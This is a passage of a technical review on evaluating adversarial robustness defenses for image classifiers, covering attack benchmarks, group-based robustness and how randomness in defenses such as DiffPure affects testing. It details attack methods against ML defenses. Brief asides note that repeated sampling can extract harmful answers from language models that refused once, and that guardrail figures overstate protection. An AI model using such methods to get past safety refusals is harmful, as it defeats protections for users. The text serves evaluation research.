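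An untargeted version of CGD found 0.3–2% more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 than the best earlier attack. This version does not use the MD loss, because an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any other class scores higher than the correct one. Most papers proposing defenses report untargeted results, so this smaller gain is more relevant to them.

The comparison with Auto-PGD is also not quite even, because Lin and colleagues tuned CGD for each defense, searching for the best initial weight, outer threshold and interval between reductions. The same weight and interval worked best everywhere, but the best starting distance for the outer threshold was 1.5ε for six defenses, 5ε for one and 8ε for the ImageNet networks. They reasonably argue that a white-box attacker can choose settings for each model. But the reported running times leave out the search, and someone testing a new defense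 would have to repeat it or risk using a weaker version of the attack. In their later work on attackers' goals, they used Auto-PGD, which they called the strongest available Lp attack that needs no tuning for each model.

CGD also missed adversarial examples that other attacks found. On one CIFAR-10 defense at 16/255, it found 308 that Auto-PGD with cross-entropy missed, but missed 164 that that attack found. Auto-PGD with DLR found the fewest adversarial examples on this defense, yet it found 79 that none of the other four attacks did, and CGD also found 79 that no other attack did. These gaps support Goodfellow's advice to bundle several attacks.

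### Sets of attacks

Croce and Hein had already combined attacks in AutoAttack, which they introduced together with Auto-PGD in 2020. AutoAttack runs two versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and one with DLR loss. It also includes FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and Square, which changes random square patches. Square needs no gradients, so it is useful when a defense obfuscates them. RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses begun in 2020, uses AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy at fixed thresholds. Lin and colleagues took their seven CIFAR-10 defenses from RobustBench.

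AutoAttack is still in regular use. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, a defense paper from October 2026, reports 52.46% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for one CIFAR-10 network, only 0.44 percentage points above the strongest earlier method. When margins are this small, the choice of attack can affect which defense appears better.

New attacks are hard to compare because papers tend to test them on different models, with different settings and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with the same limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image. It scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest successful change found by any of them. Two versions of Auto-PGD led the L∞ ranking on CIFAR-10, with scores of 97.6% and 97.5%. No attack reached 100%, which is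 another reason to combine them.

The implementation mattered almost as much as the choice of attack. On ImageNet in L∞, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one software library but 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues noted that the original code used the cross-entropy loss and the library used the DLR loss. Attack rankings may also change with newer networks. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that ordinary PGD often beat Auto-PGD on newer architectures when neither attack was tuned for them.

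Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticize AutoAttack for testing a defense at only one threshold, giving no indication of how much a stronger search might find, and not letting users adjust how much computation it uses. They built their own sets of attacks from a pool of seven methods, repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack improved the result most per unit of computation. They chose the sets using 17 defenses and tested them on 13 others.

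Across the full range of L∞ thresholds, their largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 defenses. At the standard thresholds, it did so on only 5, and robust accuracy was on average 0.2 percentage points lower under AutoAttack. The largest difference on a single defense was 0.9 points, about twice the margin in the October 2026 paper. In L2, the new set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 defenses at the standard thresholds. Because the pool contains only gradient-based attacks, Scionis and colleagues warn that it cannot reliably test defenses with obfuscated gradients.

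They also found that the ranking of defenses depends on the threshold. When they varied the L2 threshold on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defenses moved at least five places. A defense that leads at the standard threshold may therefore be a poor choice against an attacker who can make slightly larger changes.

Neither of these independent comparisons includes CGD. *CGDTest* (2023) compares a method called "constrained gradient descent" with 32 others, but that is a different algorithm, which handles constraints that the user writes as logical rules. The evidence that CGD beats Auto-PGD still comes from Lin and colleagues' own tests.

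### When only some wrong answers help the attacker

A stronger attack does not help if the evaluator counts the wrong outcomes as successes. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, gives the example of an attacker who wants self-driving cars to brake suddenly. The attacker alters speed-limit signs so that cars read them either as signs requiring an immediate stop or as limits no more than half the real ones. For a 120 km/h sign, seven misreadings would work: limits of 20, 30, 50 and 60, and the stop, no-entry and no-vehicles signs. For a 20 km/h sign, only the last three would.

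The usual measures do not fit this attacker. An untargeted test can make the network look too vulnerable because it counts the attack as a success when the network reads a 120 sign as 100, although the car would hardly slow down. A targeted test can make the network look too safe because it checks only one wrong answer, such as "stop", and misses the other six.

Group-based robustness is the probability that the attacker fails to cause any misclassification that serves their purpose. The evaluator specifies which classes the attacker starts from, which wrong classes are useful for each, and how much the attacker may change the input. The definition also covers goals that require several successes. In another of the paper's examples, a group of burglars can open a bank vault only if a face-recognition system mistakes them for three different members of staff.

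To see whether the usual measures could stand in for this one, Lin and colleagues trained networks on a collection of images of 43 types of traffic sign. They used five network architectures and two norms, and trained 100 networks for each combination, with different random initial weights. Within each combination, they compared group-based robustness with accuracy on unaltered images, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness. The correlations lay between −0.4 and 0.4, which they describe as weak or negligible. (The text says this held for every combination, while a figure caption says most.)

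Two networks that look equally robust in the usual tests can therefore differ in how well they resist this attacker. The comparison is limited, though, because the networks within each combination differed only in their initial weights and had similar scores on the usual measures. Correlations tend to be weak when one quantity hardly varies, so they might be stronger across defenses that differ more.

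The simplest way to measure group-based robustness is to run a separate targeted attack for every useful class, but this becomes slow when there are many. Lin and colleagues adapted the MD loss to cover a whole set T of useful classes in one attack. Their MDMAX loss compares the classes outside T with the highest-scoring class inside it:

MDMAX = Σ over i not in T of ReLU(Zᵢ + δ − max over t in T of Zₜ).

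If "stop" has a logit of 2.0, "no entry" has 1.8, and the classes outside T have 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5, the loss is 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9. The attack concentrates on "stop" because it has the higher logit of the two useful classes, but can switch to "no entry" if that class's logit becomes higher. A second loss, MDMUL, computes the MD sum for each useful class, here 1.9 and 2.3, and multiplies the results. The product reaches zero as soon as any useful class has the highest logit overall. In practice, the attack adds the logarithms of the sums to avoid very large numbers.

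On ImageNet with 50 useful classes, attacking a batch of ten images took about 280 seconds with separate attacks and about 5 seconds with MDMAX. The single attack usually found somewhat fewer adversarial examples. On the traffic signs, attacks using the two new losses succeeded 0.62 to 1.04 times as often as the separate attacks. An evaluator who used only the new losses could therefore overstate robustness. Lin and colleagues ran the separate attacks when they measured group-based robustness.

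In the burglar example, Lin and colleagues used the MD loss to estimate which burglar could most easily pass for which member of staff. Trying the most promising pairs first reduced the number of attempts by up to 99% compared with choosing pairs at random. This test used ImageNet object classes in place of people, because they could not find or train a good enough face-recognition defense with more than 60 identities.

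They also changed adversarial training to focus on the misclassifications that matter, which raised group-based robustness by up to 3.52 times without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. Evaluators have to check this accuracy separately for the classes the attacker wants to imitate. A network that never outputs "stop" would resist every attack meant to produce that output and might keep a high average accuracy, but it would be useless for driving.

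A similar problem arises in evaluating guardrails, the separate safety filters that developers place in front of language models. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that published safety figures usually combine the guardrail's refusals with the model's own, so a guardrail can be credited with stopping attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

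## Testing a defense that uses randomness

Fixing the random seed of a randomized defense makes it deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas and Bauer, with Matthew Jagielski and Nicholas Carlini of Google and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible. They argue that it helps attackers who keep trying, adds little robustness of its own, and makes a defense harder to test.

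### The three defenses

Randomized smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) describe it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the top class has a probability of at least p_A under this noise, and every other class has at most p_B. Then the most probable answer stays the same for any change with an L2 size below

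R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defense estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies, and the certificate holds with high probability. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes smaller than 0.5, with a network that classified 67% correctly when no one attacked it.

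The energy-based defense comes from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019). Their network classifies images and also scores how likely an image is to belong with its training data. The defense adds noise to the input image, then adjusts the image step by step to raise that score, which should remove the attacker's change.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a defense that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure adds noise to the input, uses the diffusion model to clean up the noisy image, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise must be strong enough to mask the attacker's change but weak enough to preserve the object in the picture.

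### Repeated attempts

Lucas and colleagues took the name "Nag Factor" from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Their attacker submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. If a randomized classifier labels an image correctly with probability p on each try, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. If p were 0.95 for every test image, about 36% of the images would survive 20 tries. With a fixed seed, resubmitting an image would not change the answer, so 95% would survive on average.

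This holds only on average over images and seeds, though Lucas and colleagues present it as a guarantee for each image. About one seed in 20 gives the wrong answer for such an image, and with that seed the attacker succeeds on every try. The size of the effect also depends on how the errors are spread across images. If a classifier were always right on 95% of images and always wrong on the rest, resubmitting an image would gain the attacker nothing.

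To measure the effect on randomized smoothing, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. They divided the answers into groups, took the majority vote in each group, and calculated how often the vote was wrong. With repeated attempts, the randomized version did worse than the deterministic one at every group size they tried, including the 100 copies per vote that Cohen and colleagues had used. These errors occurred on ordinary test images, without any adversarial change.

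Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, applied the idea to DiffPure and tested every image ten times. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure was right in 90.98% of individual attempts, but it was right all ten times on only 76.56% of images. Under their attack at 8/255, these figures fell to 42.54% and 22.66%. They also placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network that had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own. The combination was right in 53.65% of individual attempts and right all ten times on 35.55% of images. Wang and colleagues recommend testing each image at least as many times as a real attacker could submit it.

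Randomness hinders an attacker more when the attack must succeed every time, as it must for the protester in Bauer's 2019 slides, who has to fool a camera in every frame. A fixed seed only keeps an attacker from benefiting by resubmitting the same image. A persistent attacker could still submit a different altered image after each failure, which the Nag Factor comparison leaves out.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so repeated sampling can produce a harmful answer to a prompt that the model refused the first time. Safety evaluations that check one answer per prompt can miss these answers, a problem Beyer and colleagues raised in 2025.

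### How much robustness remains with a fixed seed

Lucas and colleagues next attacked each defense with and without a fixed seed. For smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each vote used around five noisy copies. They concluded that smoothing's measured robustness comes from combining several answers, which does not require new noise each time. The two versions of the energy-based defense performed nearly identically at all four thresholds they tested.

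DiffPure's robust accuracy, however, fell from 88% to 67% when Lucas and colleagues fixed the seed. It was 83% when the defense alternated between two seeds, and it matched the original with three. They stress that the deterministic version kept 76% of the original robustness. Their general statement that making a defense deterministic "does not reduce robustness" fits their results for the other two defenses, but not DiffPure's loss of 21 percentage points.

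They also describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random component. In the method Nie and colleagues published, however, the diffusion model adds more random noise as it cleans the image. If this later noise still varied in the fixed-seed test, the 67% was measured on a defense that was still partly random. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), Liu, Liu and colleagues found that their DiffPure-style defense kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew the later noise as well.

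The attack on the randomized version was probably also too weak to show much about how robust the defense is. Lucas and colleagues do not state the threshold for the DiffPure test, but 88% is close to the 89.26% that Liu and colleagues measured for DiffPure on unaltered images, so the attack seems to have changed few answers.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tried to separate real robustness from the effect of a hindered attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ordinary PGD left their purification defense with 71.9% robust accuracy. Averaging gradients over many noise draws lowered this to 59.3%, and fixing all the noise lowered it to 23.7%. The attacks also changed the image in different directions. Changes computed for two different seeds had a correlation of only 0.08, and averaging gradients raised the correlation with the fixed-seed attack only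 to 0.17. An attack that averages over noise finds a change that works moderately well for many draws, but the defense uses only one.

Liu and Wei call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to the attacker's difficulty in finding a good change. Whether that difficulty counts as real protection depends on what the attacker can know. An attacker who knows the fixed seed can tailor the change to the noise. If the noise is fresh, a single change has to work for many possible draws, and even the best one may often fail. For a single attempt, a randomized defense is therefore at least as robust as its fixed-seed version is on average against an attacker who knows the seed. Carlini and colleagues' guidelines allow a defender to keep fresh random numbers secret, so the fixed-seed result alone does not show that the randomized defense is equally weak.

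### Stronger tests of DiffPure

Later attacks on the randomized version show that much of its apparent strength came from weak tests. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the use of AutoAttack and approximate gradients against DiffPure and recommended PGD with full gradients averaged over noise draws. *ADBM* (2024) used a similar attack with more draws and steps.

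Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients through the diffusion model. For example, rounding sometimes made an attack compute the gradient for slightly different time steps from those the defense had used. They corrected the errors and repeated several attacks, including DiffHammer. They also tested a majority vote over ten cleaned copies, which makes the answer less dependent on any one random draw.

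The table shows results for DiffPure and close variants on CIFAR-10. The networks and image samples differ between rows, so small differences in the results mean little.

| Test | How the noise was treated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | New noise, one attempt | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | New noise, one attempt | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | New noise, one attempt | 45.83% |
| Wang and colleagues | New noise, average of ten attempts | 42.54% |
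| Kassis and colleagues | New noise, majority vote of ten copies | 38.28–39.45% |
| Wang and colleagues | New noise, right in all ten attempts | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | New noise, right in all ten attempts | 10.16–17.19% |
| Liu and Wei | Noise fixed and known to the attacker | 23.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Noise fixed and known to the attacker | 16.8% |

Better attacks cut the single-attempt figure from about 71% to the low forties. The remaining gap to the fixed-noise results may be real protection from secret noise, or future attacks may narrow it further. Randomness seems to help DiffPure mainly against an attacker with one attempt, since after ten attempts the randomized defense does about as badly as the fixed one.

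Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack that makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels and limits them with LPIPS instead of an Lp-norm. The attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack, and a much better result for its own purifier.

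*Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) proposes a noisier cleaning process and reports that robust accuracy rises steadily with the amount of new noise. Accuracy could rise because the defense protects better, because the noise hinders the attack used in the test, or both. A test with a fixed random seed would help to distinguish these explanations.

Running an attack for long enough is still a problem in evaluations. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests purifiers on images of web-shop pages with an attack that averages over noise draws. Rescoring the results with 32 new noise draws changed robust accuracy by at most 2.6 points for three of the purifiers. The length of the attack mattered more than this noise. In a check on 20 pages, extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a run of Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one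 purifier and 15 for another.

### An earlier critique of random defenses

The closest earlier critique is *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), which studied defenses that randomly transform an image before classifying it. Evaluators had broken five such defenses by averaging gradients over many random draws, and most researchers assumed that this averaging was necessary. Gao and colleagues removed the averaging and usually ran the attack with smaller steps, more steps or both. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. An ordinary attack already averages over the randomness to some extent because it uses a new random draw at each step.

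For defenses with more randomness, they describe a trade-off. Random transformations cause errors, so developers train the network to ignore them, but a network that ignores the transformations perfectly gives the same answers as one without the defense. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts numbers into two classes, centered on −1 and +1, by looking at the sign. The defense adds a random number that averages 1. The developer then moves the boundary between the classes to compensate, and finally takes a majority vote over many draws. If both the data and the noise have a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move each number by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

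| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random number added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Boundary moved to compensate | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the noise helps until the majority vote removes its effect. But as a share of all inputs, correct answers under attack fall from 69% to 61% when the defense adds noise. The apparent gain arises because the noise makes the classifier wrong on some inputs before the attack begins. The example does not cover DiffPure's cleaning step, which can remove part of the attacker's change, and Liu and Wei's 23.7% suggests that this step gives some protection.

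### Searching a small slice of the input space

A deterministic defense also allows a test that does not depend on gradients. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, far too many to try every combination of changes. Lucas and colleagues proposed exhaustively searching a small part of the space of possible changes, a method they call Subspace Grid-sweep. The evaluator chooses one to six directions in which the image can change, divides each into equal steps, and tests every combination within the threshold. Six directions with nine values each give at most 9⁶, or 531,441, images.

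The evaluator then runs PGD and a random search within the same slice, with the random search trying as many points as the grid. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the defense probably has obfuscated gradients. This comparison requires a deterministic defense, because with a randomized one the same grid point could be adversarial on one try but not the next.

Lucas and colleagues demonstrated the method on k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k strongest signals in a layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken this defense, whose output has sudden jumps. The table shows how many of the vulnerable images each method found at an L2 threshold of 0.5. An image counts as vulnerable if at least one method found an adversarial example for it.

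| Network | Grid | Random search | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

PGD found every vulnerable image on the undefended network within ten starts, but still missed 9% on the defended one after 20. The difference was clearest with six directions, where the grid found every known vulnerable image and PGD with 20 starts found 83%.

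This is good evidence that the defense hides adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks, but evaluators already knew that about k-Winners-Take-All, which is not a randomized defense. The paper does not apply the search to the fixed-seed versions of smoothing, the energy-based defense or DiffPure.

Six directions are also a tiny part of a 3,072-dimensional space. If the grid finds nothing, the image may still have adversarial examples in other directions or between grid points. PGD may also work well within a slice and fail in the full space, or the reverse. The method can therefore expose a weak attack, but it cannot show that a defense is robust.

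### The case for keeping randomness

Fixing the seed removes the certificate from randomized smoothing, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge. The certificate holds only if the noisy copies are a fair sample of how the classifier behaves under all possible noise. They are no longer a fair sample when an attacker knows the exact noise and can look for a change that works against those copies. In the experiments, knowing the noise gave PGD almost no advantage once the vote used five or more copies, but a stronger attack might benefit more.

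Bauer and Lucas have also worked on a certified defense that uses randomness, RS-Del, which they presented with Huang, Marchant and others at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. RS-Del classifies many copies of an input, each with random parts deleted, and combines the answers. Its certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Randomness also helps against black-box attackers, who can see only the model's answers. Many of their methods make a small change to an image, check whether the answer moves in the right direction, and repeat. Random variation in the answers makes this harder, especially for an attacker who can submit only a few images. Lucas and colleagues accept this benefit, but point out that it also prevents evaluators from using black-box attacks to check for obfuscated gradients. Gao and colleagues also accept the benefit in their blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing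 defenses protect your models?*, but they found no evidence that any random pre-processing other than randomized smoothing works against white-box attackers.

An attacker can work around some of this randomness by repeating queries. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker submitted each test input several times and discarded the inputs that received inconsistent answers. Discarding them made the later attack more successful.

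Game theory also supports using randomness. Suppose a defender has two classifiers, and the attacker can fool either one but has no single change that fools both. An attacker who knows which classifier the defender will use always succeeds, but succeeds only half the time if the defender chooses by a coin toss after the attacker has committed to a change. In *Randomization Matters* (2020), Pinot and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the data, for any deterministic classifier there is a randomized one that does better.

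Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues (2023) qualified this in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proving that for any randomized classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. But that classifier may not be among those the developer started with, and the proof does not make it easy to train. In the coin-toss example, randomness helps because the attacker has only one attempt. With two attempts at the same change, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time, and with five, about 97%.
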